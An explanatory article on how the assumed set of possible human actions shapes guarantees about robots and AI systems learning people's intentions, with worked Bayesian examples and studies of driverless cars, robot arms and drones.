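# The set of human actions assumed possible in guarantees about learning from people

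## How a set of possible human actions enters a guarantee about learning

A machine can learn what a person wants by observing what the person does. For example, a robot can infer where a pedestrian is heading from their first few steps, and developers of language models estimate people's preferences from their choices between pairs of answers. Researchers sometimes prove guarantees about this kind of learning, such as that the machine will identify the person's goal within ten observations. Every such proof assumes a limited set of possible human actions, because a person who might do anything might also mislead the machine throughout. This set largely determines how strong the guarantee is and which people it covers.

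A car turning left across a junction, for example, has to predict from a second or two of motion whether an oncoming driver will turn or go straight on. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a crash on June 3, 2022 in which the software of one of the company's driverless robotaxis got this wrong. The robotaxi was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn right, into its path. The prediction was reasonable because the other car was in a lane for right turns and buses only, though it was also doing about 40 mph against a limit of 25. The robotaxi braked hard to avoid a head-on crash. The other driver then left the lane, went straight through the junction and hit the robotaxi at the right rear. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type, and the police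 put most of the blame on the other driver.

Anyone proving how soon a car will identify an oncoming driver's intention has to decide whether the set of possible actions includes rare ones, such as going straight from a right-turn lane.

### Belief and the model of the person

The learner (here, the car's software) starts with a list of hypotheses about the person, in this case that the driver will turn or that the driver will go straight. It assigns each hypothesis a probability, and these probabilities make up its belief. After each observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how probable the observed action would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the two hypotheses start at 50% each and the oncoming car slows down. If drivers who are about to turn slow down 60% of the time, and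 drivers who are going straight do so 20% of the time, the belief in a turn rises to 75%.

The 60% and the 20% come from an intent model, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation for every goal or preference the person might have. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), for example, a robot considers all the valid policies for a given goal, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act in every situation. It weights these policies equally and calculates how likely the person's latest action is under that mixture. The same calculation identifies the situations in which people with different goals would act most differently, where the person's next action helps most to distinguish between the goals.

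More often, researchers start from a reward function, which scores each possible course of action by how well it serves what the person wants. A perfectly rational person would always take the option with the highest score. Real people do not, so the noisily rational model (also called Boltzmann-rational) makes better options exponentially more likely without ruling out the worse ones:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

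The rationality parameter β controls how strongly the modelled person favours better options. If the rewards of two options differ by one point, the modelled person picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and about 95% of the time at β = 3. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for the exponential form. Among all models of a person who, on average, gets within some fixed distance of the best reward, it requires the fewest assumptions (it has maximum entropy), and a greater distance corresponds to a smaller β. The model is now used well beyond robotics. It is the standard account of how people choose between two outputs when language models are trained on human feedback, and according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), practitioners usually hold β fixed as a single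 measure of how noisy that feedback is.

### A guarantee over a set of actions

The time to learn is the number of observations, or seconds, until the learner's belief in the true hypothesis reaches a target, such as 90%. The admissible set contains the human actions that the analysis treats as possible at a given moment. Under a worst-case guarantee, the learner reaches the target within N observations for every sequence of actions drawn from this set. At its largest, the set contains everything the person could do and is then usually written U.

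The word "every" covers only sequences of actions from the admissible set. If an analyst removes actions from the set, fewer sequences remain to check, so N can only fall or stay the same, and the guarantee covers fewer people. Two engineers can analyse the same learner with different sets and correctly arrive at 13 observations and at 2. A claim that a car will know an oncoming driver's intention within 13 observations is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set.

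*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) makes the same kind of claim for AI systems in general, not only cars. For a chatbot, a human action might be a typed prompt, a thumbs-up or an online purchase. Bajcsy and Fisac call a system's situation safe if the system has some policy that avoids failure for all human behaviour allowed by a "predictive action bound". Designers can set the bound to include every action a person could take, or draw it more tightly, for instance to leave out a person who knowingly does something harmful. The bound is one of the conditions of their theorem about safety filters (software that replaces a system's intended action when that action could lead to failure), so the theorem covers any human behaviour inside the bound and none outside it.

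The set of possible actions is easy to miss in some related work, such as goal recognition design, where researchers rearrange environments so that an observer can tell early where an agent is heading. Their standard measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) calculates this for one model of an agent at a time, by following the model's path to each goal and counting the opening actions that all the paths share. Because there is only one path per goal, the set contains a single action in each situation for a given goal. The result is a worst case over goals, but not over the ways an agent might pursue them.

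Robot planners often rely on a forecast of what they will learn instead of a guarantee. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026), a planner updates its belief on hypothetical future observations and tracks the remaining uncertainty to estimate when another agent's intent will become clear. The estimate holds for the scenarios the planner simulates, but an agent who behaves differently can keep the planner uncertain for longer.

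How much that matters depends on what the robot does with the estimate. A self-driving car may plan one shared stretch of motion that is safe whatever the other driver intends, then a separate branch for each intention. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such methods, a car that branches before it has worked out what the other driver intends may commit to a dangerous plan. If it branches late, it has to keep a fallback ready for conflicting futures over a longer stretch, so it drives too cautiously.

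### Learning as a system that the person steers

To find the worst case, an analyst has to search over sequences of human actions. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, showed how to do this with standard tools from control theory. Control theorists describe a system by a state, an input, and a rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, and the input the driver's steering. Bajcsy and colleagues took the learner's estimate as the state and the person's actions as the input. Each action shifts the estimate, much as each turn of the wheel shifts the car. (Calling the actions an input does not mean that the robot controls the person. If anything the person steers the learner.)

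The probability of an action usually depends on where the person is, so the full state z has two parts: the person's physical state x and the learner's estimate. One human action u updates both:

next x = f_H(x, u)

next estimate = f_L(estimate, x, u)

With two hypotheses, the estimate can be a single number, the probability the learner assigns to one of them, and f_L is then Bayes' rule. The scheme also fits a learner that keeps one best guess and, after each observation, shifts it slightly in the direction that makes the observed action more probable.

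The target becomes a region in this combined space. It contains every point at which the belief in the true hypothesis is at least 90%, wherever the person happens to be standing. Let l(z) be the distance from z to the region, counted as negative inside it. The calculation starts at a final time T, where the value V(z) simply equals l(z), and works backwards one step at a time:

V at time t, from z = the smaller of l(z) and [the minimum, over actions u in the admissible set, of V at time t + 1, from the state that u leads to]

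V measures the closest the learner gets to the target within the time horizon. If V is zero or less at the starting point, the learner reaches the target within that horizon. The time to learn is the shortest horizon for which this happens.

The minimum in square brackets gives the best-case time to learn, in which the person always picks the action that brings the learner to the truth soonest. Replacing it with a maximum gives the worst case, in which the person delays the learner for as long as the set permits. The guarantee assumes only that a driver's actions stay inside the set, since the time to learn then falls between these two extremes. Because the analyst does not know which hypothesis is true, Bajcsy and colleagues repeat the calculation for each one and keep the longest time. For a simulated junction, they used that time to set when a robot car may stop guarding against both of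 the other driver's possible manoeuvres.

The admissible set appears in the formula only once, as the range of the inner minimum or maximum. Bajcsy and colleagues discuss two choices for it. The first is U, and the second is only those actions in U to which the intent model, for the goal under analysis, gives a probability of at least δ, the likelihood threshold. The second set equals U when δ is zero, and higher thresholds exclude the less likely actions.

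An earlier paper by an overlapping group, *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), modelled a pedestrian who either walks nearly straight ahead or wanders in random directions. The learner started with a 10% belief that the pedestrian was walking nearly straight, and the target was 90%. With a threshold of 0.3, recognising a pedestrian who really was walking nearly straight took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds. It was fastest when the pedestrian walked dead ahead and slowest when they kept to a heading 15 degrees off, the least likely direction the threshold allowed.

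The surroundings also affect how quickly a robot can learn. Bajcsy and colleagues gave a robot in a simulated bookshop a model in which a pedestrian was heading for the door, and computed the least time the robot would need to discover that the model was wrong. This ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the pedestrian started. In the open space near the door, a pedestrian going elsewhere can reveal the error by walking away from the door. In a cramped corner, every step that avoids a collision is ambiguous, so even the most informative movements can't reveal the error immediately.

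The formulation is still in use. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, calls it the precursor of safety filters that treat a robot's belief as part of the state and the robot's actions as a way to gather information.

### A worked example with three actions

A small example that can be worked by hand shows the role of the set. A person has goal A or goal B and at each step takes one of three actions, a, m or b. The surroundings never change, so the intent model gives the same probabilities at every step.

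| Action | Probability under A | Probability under B | Evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.10 | +1.792 |
| m | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.182 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.65 | −1.872 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. The odds on A are the belief in A divided by the belief in B. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds by this ratio, so it adds its entry in the last column to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). An even prior means log-odds of 0, and a belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.197. So if A is true, a learner with an even prior needs entries that sum to at least 2.197 to reach 90% belief in A. From an even prior, one a raises the belief in A to 86%, one m raises it to 54.5%, and one b lowers it to 13%.

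Suppose A is true and the person may take any action in some admissible set. Let d be the smallest entry in the evidence column among those actions. If d is positive, every observation adds at least d to the log-odds, which reach 2.197 after at most 2.197 ÷ d observations, rounded up to a whole number. This bound is tight, because a person who keeps repeating the action with the smallest entry takes exactly that long. If d is zero or negative, the person can repeat that action forever and the belief in A never rises. A bound therefore exists exactly when every admissible action is evidence for A. The same test works for B with the signs reversed.

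With more than two hypotheses, every action in the set has to favour the truth over each rival separately. If some action doesn't favour the truth over one rival, the person can keep repeating it, and that rival will never become less probable relative to the truth.

The table below applies the test at several thresholds.

| Actions admitted | If A is true | Worst-case time to learn A | If B is true | Worst-case time to learn B |
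|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | a, m, b | never guaranteed | a, m, b | never guaranteed |
| δ = 0.2 | a, m | 13 steps | m, b | never guaranteed |
| δ = 0.27 | a, m | 13 steps | b | 2 steps |
| δ = 0.5 | a | 2 steps | b | 2 steps |
| δ above 0.60, up to 0.65 | none | no action left | b | 2 steps |
| δ above 0.65 | none | no action left | none | no action left |

If every action is assumed possible, a person whose goal is A can take action b at every step, and the learner grows more and more confident of B. Setting δ = 0.2 rules this out. The worst such a person can then do is take m every time, which adds 0.182 to the log-odds of A per step. Twelve steps bring the learner's belief in A to 89.9%, just short of 90%, so the bound is 13 steps. The same threshold also allows m for a person whose goal is B, and there the guarantee fails. Because m is slightly more likely under A, a person who keeps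 taking it slowly moves the learner towards the wrong goal.

For B, the result goes directly from no guarantee to a bound of two steps between δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.27, because m has probability 0.25 under B and drops out once δ exceeds that. (Bajcsy and colleagues used 0.27 for their simulated oncoming driver.) Under A, m has probability 0.30, so it takes a higher threshold to remove it and lower the bound from 13 steps to 2. The person and the learner are the same in every row. The rows differ only in whether the analyst counts m, a mildly ambiguous action, as possible.

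When the threshold is above 0.65, no action passes under either goal. The set is then empty, so a guarantee about every sequence drawn from it is true but applies to nobody.

The prior affects how long learning takes but not whether a bound exists. If the learner starts with a 10% belief in A, its log-odds for A must rise from −2.197 to +2.197, which takes 25 steps at δ = 0.2 instead of 13.

In this example, the person's least informative choice is the same at every step, so a single division gives the answer. When the situation changes between steps, a person trying to stay ambiguous might take a revealing action now to reach a place where later actions reveal little, such as the cramped corner of the bookshop. The backward calculation is needed to account for that tradeoff.

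### The average case

These are all worst cases. A person who has goal A and follows the intent model does much better. They take a 60% of the time, m 30% and b 10%, which adds 0.943 units of evidence per step on average. Dividing 2.197 by 0.943 gives about 2.3 steps.

That figure is a lower bound because it leaves out the overshoot, the amount by which the last observation carries the total evidence past the target. Under Wald's equation of 1946, the mean number of steps times the mean evidence per step equals the target plus the average overshoot. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) sets out this result in its account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work in sequential analysis, the study of when to stop collecting data. The overshoot is large here because a single observation of a adds 1.792 even when the learner needs only a little more. Including it raises the average to about 3.7 steps. Some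 36% of runs finish in two steps, 58% within three and 78% within four.

The guarantee for A at δ = 0.2 is more than three times as long as the average, as expected of a worst case. The average also includes runs with action b, which the person takes one time in ten, while the guarantee excludes them. In about a quarter of runs, a person who follows the model for A exactly takes b at least once before the belief reaches 90%, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Most of these runs still end well before step 13. A few do not, and no fixed number of steps covers them all, because there can always be a longer string of b's. A threshold can thus exclude people whom the intent model describes exactly.

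### The options the person was choosing among

In the example, the set of actions limits which observations may arrive. It also has a different role inside the intent model. The noisily rational rule makes an option's probability proportional to exp(β × reward), so calculating the probability requires a list of all the options and the sum of exp(β × reward) over them. Jeon and colleagues call this list the choice set, and they spend much of their paper working out what it should be for different kinds of human behaviour. When a person compares two robot motions, the choice set contains those two motions. When a person demonstrates a task, the learner has to suppose that the choice set contains every motion the person could have demonstrated. When someone switches a robot off, the choice set contains switching off and doing nothing, and the action is informative because the person could have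 left the robot running.

The three-action example shows the difference between the learner's choice set and the analyst's admissible set. Suppose the person can choose only a or b, and the learner's choice set reflects this. The probabilities under A rescale from 0.60 and 0.10 to 0.857 and 0.143, and those under B rescale to 0.133 and 0.867. The evidence from observing a once then rises from 1.792 to 1.861. Every update the learner makes changes, even for people who would never have taken m. Now suppose instead that m stays in the choice set, but the analyst removes it from the admissible set for A, leaving only a. The learner's updates and behavior stay the same, but the guarantee changes from 13 steps to 2.

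Every admissible action should also be in the choice set, the options the learner's intent model assumes the human is choosing from. If the human takes an action m that the choice set leaves out, m has probability zero under every hypothesis, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. If the choice set is wrong but still includes every action the human takes, the evidence is skewed without an undefined result to reveal the error.

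The choice set also explains the result in the first row of the table. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of all the options in the choice set add up to one, so the true hypothesis cannot give every option a higher probability than its rival does. At least one option must be no more probable under the true hypothesis than under the rival. If the admissible set equals the choice set, the person may take that option at every step, and by the test above no bound exists. Bajcsy and colleagues describe the worst-case time under U as very conservative, but for any Bayesian learner whose intent model spreads its probability over all of U, it is infinite in every environment. A finite guarantee requires the admissible set to exclude at least one option in the choice set.

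The argument applies to human feedback with little change. When a person compares two answers from a language model, the probabilities of the two choices add up to one under every hypothesis about the person's preferences. So if the true hypothesis and a rival assign different probabilities to the choices, one choice is evidence for the true hypothesis and the other is evidence against it, though not always equally strong. If they assign the same probabilities, neither choice helps to distinguish them. If the analysis allows both choices at every comparison, the person can always make the one that is evidence against the true hypothesis, and no number of comparisons guarantees that the learner will find it.

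## Admitting every action the person could take

An analyst who admits every action needs no theory of the person's mind and so cannot get one wrong. Bansal and colleagues showed how a wrong theory can cause a collision. Their robot used a standard Bayesian predictor built on the assumption that a person crossing a room was heading for one of two goals. The person instead walked straight between them towards a third, and the predictor gave that path too little probability. A robot that keeps clear of every place the person could reach needs no list of goals, so its guarantee also covers people who have a goal nobody thought of, change their minds, or have no goal.

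### Everywhere the person could be

The full forward reachable set contains every state the person could be in after a given time, whatever actions they take. If someone can walk in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, the set is a disc centred on their current position, with a radius of 0.8 metres after half a second and 3.2 metres after two seconds. The planner treats the whole disc as occupied.

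The disc depends only on where the person is now and how fast people can move, so a robot that has watched someone for an hour plans around them as it would around a stranger. Bansal and colleagues count this as a drawback, along with how much the method slows the robot.

The delay depends largely on how long the machine takes to become harmless. A robot arm can stop in a fraction of a second, so it only has to avoid a small disc around the person. An oncoming car at 40 mph covers more than 50 metres in three seconds. A self-driving car that had to avoid everywhere that car could reach in that time could rarely turn left across traffic.

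### Planning against the most harmful action

Avoiding every position the person could reach at each future moment is stricter than safety requires, because the machine can react as the person moves. Modeling the interaction as a zero-sum game accounts for these reactions. The machine tries to stay as far as possible from failure, and an imaginary opponent chooses the person's actions to bring failure as close as possible.

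Bajcsy and Fisac write this game for AI systems in general. They define a margin that measures how far the system is from failure and turns negative once failure occurs. Leaving out chance events, the value of a state is:

V(state) = the maximum, over the machine's actions, of [the minimum, over the person's actions, of the smaller of the present margin and V at the next state]

If V is zero or more, the machine has a policy that avoids failure whatever the person does. Otherwise, the opponent can force a failure.

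A robot arm that moves towards a person at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to brake travels 0.25 metres while braking. If a stopped arm counts as harmless, the most harmful thing the person can do is walk straight at it, which at 1.6 metres per second brings them 0.8 metres closer while it brakes. The arm can therefore keep going until the gap shrinks to 1.05 metres, when it has to start braking. The calculation uses the two speeds and the braking time, but not where the person is going.

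In the formula, the person replies after the machine has chosen, which favours the person. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, point out that the two orders of play can give different answers when motion and costs are complicated. They argue that, to guarantee safety, the robot has to plan as if it commits first and the person then picks the worst reply. A plan that is safe against that reply is safe against all the others, so the guarantee doesn't require assuming that real people behave this way.

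Bajcsy and Fisac argue for the same approach with chatbots. In their example, a child asks for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells them to take a bowl. Some children would put a metal bowl in the microwave. A chatbot that plans for the worst possible response specifies a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

### Robots that plan this way now

Worst-case planning is established practice in factories where people and robot arms share a workspace. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, a system that offers guarantees for "arbitrary human motion". In each control cycle, the system plans one more step of the arm's task followed by a full braking manoeuvre. It then compares the space the arm will sweep with the space the person could reach in that time. If the plan passes the check, the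 arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

To measure how much work a robot arm gets done under different safety methods, researchers recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws beside a stopped arm, then simulated how the arm would have moved under each method. An arm that halted whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base completed 6.8% of the motion it would have made with no safety system. An arm that braked as late as it could while still avoiding contact completed 59.2%. An arm using SARA shield completed 92.6%, because the method lets a slow arm touch people as long as the energy of the contact stays below limits for pain and injury.

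All three methods allow for a person who can move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. Most of the gain came from better calculation and a less strict definition of failure. The last step also assumes that people do not actively move into contact that would hurt them.

Drones can be made safe in a similar way. *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that uses a forecast of the person's movements to pursue its task, but its safety rule ignores the forecast. The rule compares everywhere the drone could get to with everywhere the person could reach. The two regions may overlap, as long as the drone can still get to somewhere the person cannot reach. If the drone's region lies wholly inside the person's, a hostile person could hit the drone wherever it went, so the rule forbids any action that leads to this situation.

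Schaefer and colleagues replayed recorded human movements in simulation and deliberately made the forecasts wrong. With two people present, HumanHalo kept the drone at least half a metre away in every run, while the rival methods did so in 89% to 98% of runs. With one person in open space, the drone took an average of 4.19 seconds to reach its goal under HumanHalo and 3.96 seconds with no safety rule. In a corridor two metres wide, with a ceiling too low for the drone to fly over the person, the drone again never came too close, but it reached its goal in only 82% of runs. Beyond the next step, the guarantee also assumes that the drone will always have a safe action available, which Schaefer and colleagues tested by experiment but did not prove.

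Other researchers are trying to shrink the set. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, call existing certifiable methods highly conservative because they assume worst-case motion at all times. Their method instead uses recorded movements to learn where each joint of the body is likely to be next. The worst-case region for a joint has 7.6 times the volume of the typical learned region. If both were spheres, their radii would be about 55 and 28 centimetres. The smaller regions more often fail to contain the joint. In 265 billion simulated placements of a person near the robot, they led to four dangerous failures, while the worst-case regions led to none.

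Christie and Losey let the designer choose how far the imaginary opponent may stray from a forecast of the person. They write that a drone may end up always moving away if the person can take any action at any time. In their simulations with up to ten people, letting the opponent stray further produced fewer collisions and longer paths.

### Why an unrestricted person can prevent learning

None of these robots has to learn what the person wants. When a robot does have to learn this, the person may "abandon any true intent", in the words of Bajcsy and colleagues, and act purely as an adversary. The worst-case learning time is then infinite, and comparing the true hypothesis with just one alternative proves this. A more general proof tracks the learner's belief across all the hypotheses at once, and needs only Bayes' rule and the fact that probabilities add up to one.

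Let b be the learner's current belief in the true hypothesis, and suppose it is below the 90% target. For each action u, let p(u) be the probability of u under the true hypothesis, according to the intent model. Let q(u) be the overall probability the learner assigns to u, averaged over all hypotheses in proportion to its belief in each.

1. By Bayes' rule, the belief in the truth after the learner sees u is b × p(u) ÷ q(u).
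2. Before seeing the action, the learner expects each u with probability q(u). Its expected new belief is therefore the sum over all actions of q(u) × b × p(u) ÷ q(u). The q(u) cancels, which leaves b times the sum of the p(u).
3. The p(u) add up to one, because the person must do something. The expected new belief is therefore b, the same as the present belief.
4. If every action raised the belief in the truth, the average would be higher than b. So at least one action leaves the belief where it is or lowers it.
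5. An unrestricted person can take that action. The belief is then still at most b, and the same argument applies to the next observation, and to every one after it.

The belief in the truth can therefore stay at or below its starting value, however long the learner watches. In the example with actions a, m and b, the three possible new beliefs of 86%, 54.5% and 13% average to the starting belief of 50% when weighted by how likely the learner thought each action was. Unless the true hypothesis predicts exactly what the learner already expects, some action lowers the belief.

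Observation can still be useful despite Step 3. The average in that step uses the learner's own forecast, which mixes all the hypotheses. If the person actually follows the intent model for their true goal, the learner's belief in that goal rises on average. The proof concerns only what an unrestricted person could do.

The person also doesn't have to intend any deceit. Suppose the walker passes between two goals and the robot starts with a 50% belief in each. By symmetry, each step straight ahead is equally likely under both goals, so the robot's belief stays at 50% for the whole approach.

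The proof still holds if the robot tries to provoke a more revealing response, for example by edging forward to see whether the person gives way. The probabilities of the person's possible responses add up to one in every situation the robot creates.

Switching to another kind of learner does not help either. If people with goal A and people with goal B can both produce any sequence of actions, the learner may see the same sequence from either, and it cannot be 90% sure of both goals at once. It can favour one goal from the start. For example, a program that always answers A is immediately right about people with goal A, but it will never learn B. A similar problem arises in reward learning, where no amount of behaviour reveals what an arbitrary demonstrator wants.

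The unrestricted set still supports one useful limit on how fast a robot can learn. Bajcsy and colleagues computed the shortest times in which a pedestrian in the simulated bookshop could reveal the error in the robot's model. They allowed the pedestrian every action, so no pedestrian could reveal the error sooner. They conclude that a robot should be more cautious around people in cramped places.

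### Guarantees about outcomes

A robot can guarantee that it will avoid colliding with a person who may take any action, because it controls its own motion and can brake whatever the person does. It has no comparable option when learning from the person, because the evidence comes entirely from the person's choices.

Such a guarantee makes the machine less efficient, and at the extreme the machine does nothing. Bajcsy and Fisac remark that if avoiding failure were enough, people could simply leave an AI system switched off. A road junction simulated by Bajcsy and colleagues shows the loss even when a car prepares for only two manoeuvres by the other driver. A car that guarded against both throughout ended up 6.88 metres short of its goal on average. A car that guarded against both only until the worst-case time to learn, computed from a restricted set of actions, ended up 3.42 metres short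 when it initially considered the two equally likely. The first kept a slightly larger gap between the cars, 0.73 metres against 0.55 on average at the closest point.

Admitting every action the person could take is less of a drawback when the machine can override the person's action before it takes effect. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove in a realistic racing simulator while software adjusted their steering, throttle and brakes. The software estimates how close the car is to leaving the track or hitting another vehicle and, when necessary, substitutes the safe action closest to the driver's own. It has no explicit model of the driver's intentions. Drivers were safer and more satisfied than with no assistance, and reported no loss of control or comfort. The software learned its estimates from simulated driving, so the evidence for its safety is this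 experiment, not a proof.

Outcome guarantees are strongest when failure can be defined without knowing the person's goals, as a collision can. Many of the harms that concern Bajcsy and Fisac cannot be defined this way. For example, an AI system may know about a person's severe allergy only because the person mentioned it. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem therefore guarantees that the system will avoid situations that it judges to be failures. If the person may say anything, including something false about the allergy, the system can satisfy the theorem and still recommend a dangerous meal. For harms like this, the guarantee about outcomes depends on what the system learns from the person.

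### What "every action" leaves out

In practice, "every action" means every action within limits that someone chose, and the limits vary.

| Study | Person | Full range of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and colleagues | Driver at a junction | Three turning rates, at a fixed 6 m/s |
| Bajcsy and colleagues | Pedestrian in a bookshop | Any heading, at 0.6 m/s or standing still |
| Schaefer and colleagues | Person near a drone | Any motion up to 1 m/s, with limited acceleration |
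| Thumm and colleagues, SARA shield | Worker beside a robot arm | Any motion up to 1.6 m/s |
| Thumm and colleagues, learned regions | Worker beside a robot arm | Any motion up to 2 m/s |

The two studies of robot arms take their different speeds from the same international standard, ISO 13855. In the braking example above, the arm has to start braking at 0.75, 1.05 or 1.25 metres when the limit on the person's speed is 1, 1.6 or 2 metres per second. Schaefer and colleagues call their limits a tunable safety parameter, and say that raising them would cover faster people but reduce efficiency somewhat.

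The guarantees do not cover people who act outside the assumed limits. In the 2026 study, Thumm and colleagues removed all movements faster than 2 metres per second from their test data, so their failure rates do not cover a worker who lunges faster than that. The simulated driver at the junction could neither brake nor accelerate. The driver in the Cruise crash was going about 40 mph, roughly three times as fast as that model allowed.

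The calculations also assume that the machine knows where the person is now, to within some error, and how bodies and vehicles move. SARA shield uses the 95th percentile of the population as its upper bound on the size of each body part, and assumes that someone will tell the system when a particularly large person is working beside it. Oh and colleagues describe such operating conditions as a social contract between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers that sets out when the robot has to be safe.

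These limits make guarantees about outcomes possible, but they don't help with guarantees about learning. A speed limit removes the same actions whatever the person's goal is. A correctly built intent model then assigns the remaining actions probabilities that still add up to one, so the same proof works.

With chatbots, there is also no physical limit like a top speed on what a person may type, and no equation of motion gives the person's next state of mind. Bajcsy and Fisac use a learned model instead of equations, so their guarantee applies to the conversation as the AI system represents it. If that representation is wrong, the person can be harmed even when every action they took was in the admissible set.

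## Admitting only actions that fit an assumed intent

If a person may take any action, no proof can guarantee that a learner will identify their goal. An analyst who wants to guarantee learning in finite time therefore has to rule some actions out, and it is natural to exclude those that a person with that goal would hardly ever take. For example, drivers who intend to turn left rarely steer right, so a guarantee about recognising left-turners can leave out the few who do.

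### One threshold, two sets

Bajcsy and colleagues do this with the likelihood threshold δ. For a person in situation x whose intent is θ*, the admissible set is

{u : P(u | x; θ*) ≥ δ}

The set of admitted actions changes as the person moves, since a step to the left may lead towards the door from one side of a room and away from it on the other. It also changes with θ*, so each hypothesis about θ* needs a separate calculation.

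Inside the set, the person can be as unhelpful as they like. The intent model gives a frequency for each action, but the guarantee ignores those frequencies and covers someone who takes the least informative admitted action every time. (The learner does use the exact probabilities in Bayes' rule, but they are part of its own software, so the analyst knows them.)

A reasonable model would give drivers who go straight on a low probability of staying in a right-turn lane. Unless δ were very low, a guarantee about recognising them would therefore leave out the driver who hit Cruise's robotaxi.

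Bansal and colleagues use the same set to analyse a learner, but a different one to predict where a person will walk. A robot in the middle of a room doesn't know which intent is the true one, so it cannot apply the threshold to θ*. Instead it averages the intent model over its current belief b, and admits whatever passes under the average:

{u : the sum over θ of b(θ) × P(u | x; θ) ≥ δ}

Predicting where a person might be in two seconds requires the set based on the robot's belief, while finding out how long the robot would take to recognise someone heading for the door requires the set that assumes the person is heading there, whatever the robot believes. Confusing the two gives wrong answers when the robot starts with a mistaken belief. In the example with actions a, m and b, suppose the learner gives goal A only a 10% chance. The average probability of action a is then 0.15, so a threshold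 of 0.2 removes it, even though people with goal A choose it most often.

The prediction is safe only if the belief-based set includes the actions the person will actually take. Bansal and colleagues therefore require that every action that passes the threshold under the person's true intent also passes under the robot's belief-weighted average over intents. A person who takes only δ-likely actions then stays inside the predicted region. They state this condition for the belief at the start of the prediction, but the belief changes along each predicted path, so the condition must hold at every belief along a path to cover the whole path.

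The three-action example shows how it can fail later. If the belief is split evenly between goals A and B and δ = 0.2, all three actions pass under the average. But a person with goal B may take m, which is slightly more common among people with goal A. After nine m's in a row, the belief in A is 84% and the average probability of b is 0.19, so the predictor excludes b, the most common action among people with goal B. Lowering the predictor's threshold avoids this. The average is never smaller than the belief in the true goal times the action's probability under that goal, so if the belief in the true goal never drops below 10%, a predictor threshold of δ ÷ 10 admits every δ-likely path.

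### When a car may commit

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the intent-based set on their simulated junction, where a robot car is trying to turn left and an oncoming driver may go straight on or turn left. Every 0.0891 seconds the robot car observes whether the driver is holding the wheel straight or turning at 3.5 radians per second to one side or the other. The driver is noisily rational, the target is a 90% belief and δ is 0.27. They restricted the actions so that even an adversarial driver would "have to eventually complete their maneuver".

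They computed the worst-case time to learn for each manoeuvre over a horizon of 20 observations and took the longer of the two. (The formula in the 2019 paper takes the shorter, evidently by mistake, because a robot that stopped guarding against both manoeuvres then might not yet know which one it faced.) At the longer time, the robot car switches from its shared plan to the branch that fits the manoeuvre it has identified.

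The comparison included a planner that guards against both manoeuvres throughout and one that commits after a fixed 0.3265 seconds. The simulations varied the cars' starting speeds, the driver's real manoeuvre and the robot's starting belief.

| Planner | Starting belief | Average distance left to goal | Average smallest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | does not matter | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
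| Commits after 0.3265 s | leans the right way | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Commits after 0.3265 s | leans the wrong way | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Commits after 0.3265 s | even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Commits at the worst-case time to learn | leans the right way | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Commits at the worst-case time to learn | leans the wrong way | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |
| Commits at the worst-case time to learn | even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

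A negative gap means the cars overlapped. The planner with the fixed time collided unless its starting belief was right. Waiting for the worst-case time kept the average gap positive whatever the starting belief, and within 19 centimetres of that of the most cautious planner.

The starting belief still makes a large difference to progress, 2.33 metres against 5.25. The length of the wait can hardly explain this, because the car doesn't know which manoeuvre is real and so waits for the longer of the two learning times. The likelier reason is that the planner weights each branch by the current belief, so a car that starts out favouring the real manoeuvre spends the wait moving into position for it.

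The experiment supports the choice of commitment time better than the safety of the car. The planner penalizes collisions heavily but doesn't strictly forbid them. For the planner that waits, the standard deviation of the smallest gap was between 0.77 and 0.88 metres, more than the average gap, so the averages don't rule out contact in some runs. The simulated driver also always intended one of the two manoeuvres and never tried to stay ambiguous for as long as the set allows.

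The list of steering actions is also coarse. A car moving at 6 metres per second and turning at 3.5 radians per second follows a circle of radius 1.7 metres, much tighter than a real car can manage. To make an ordinary left turn, a driver in this model has to alternate between going straight and turning this sharply. Whether a given action counts as likely depends a good deal on which steering actions the analyst listed.

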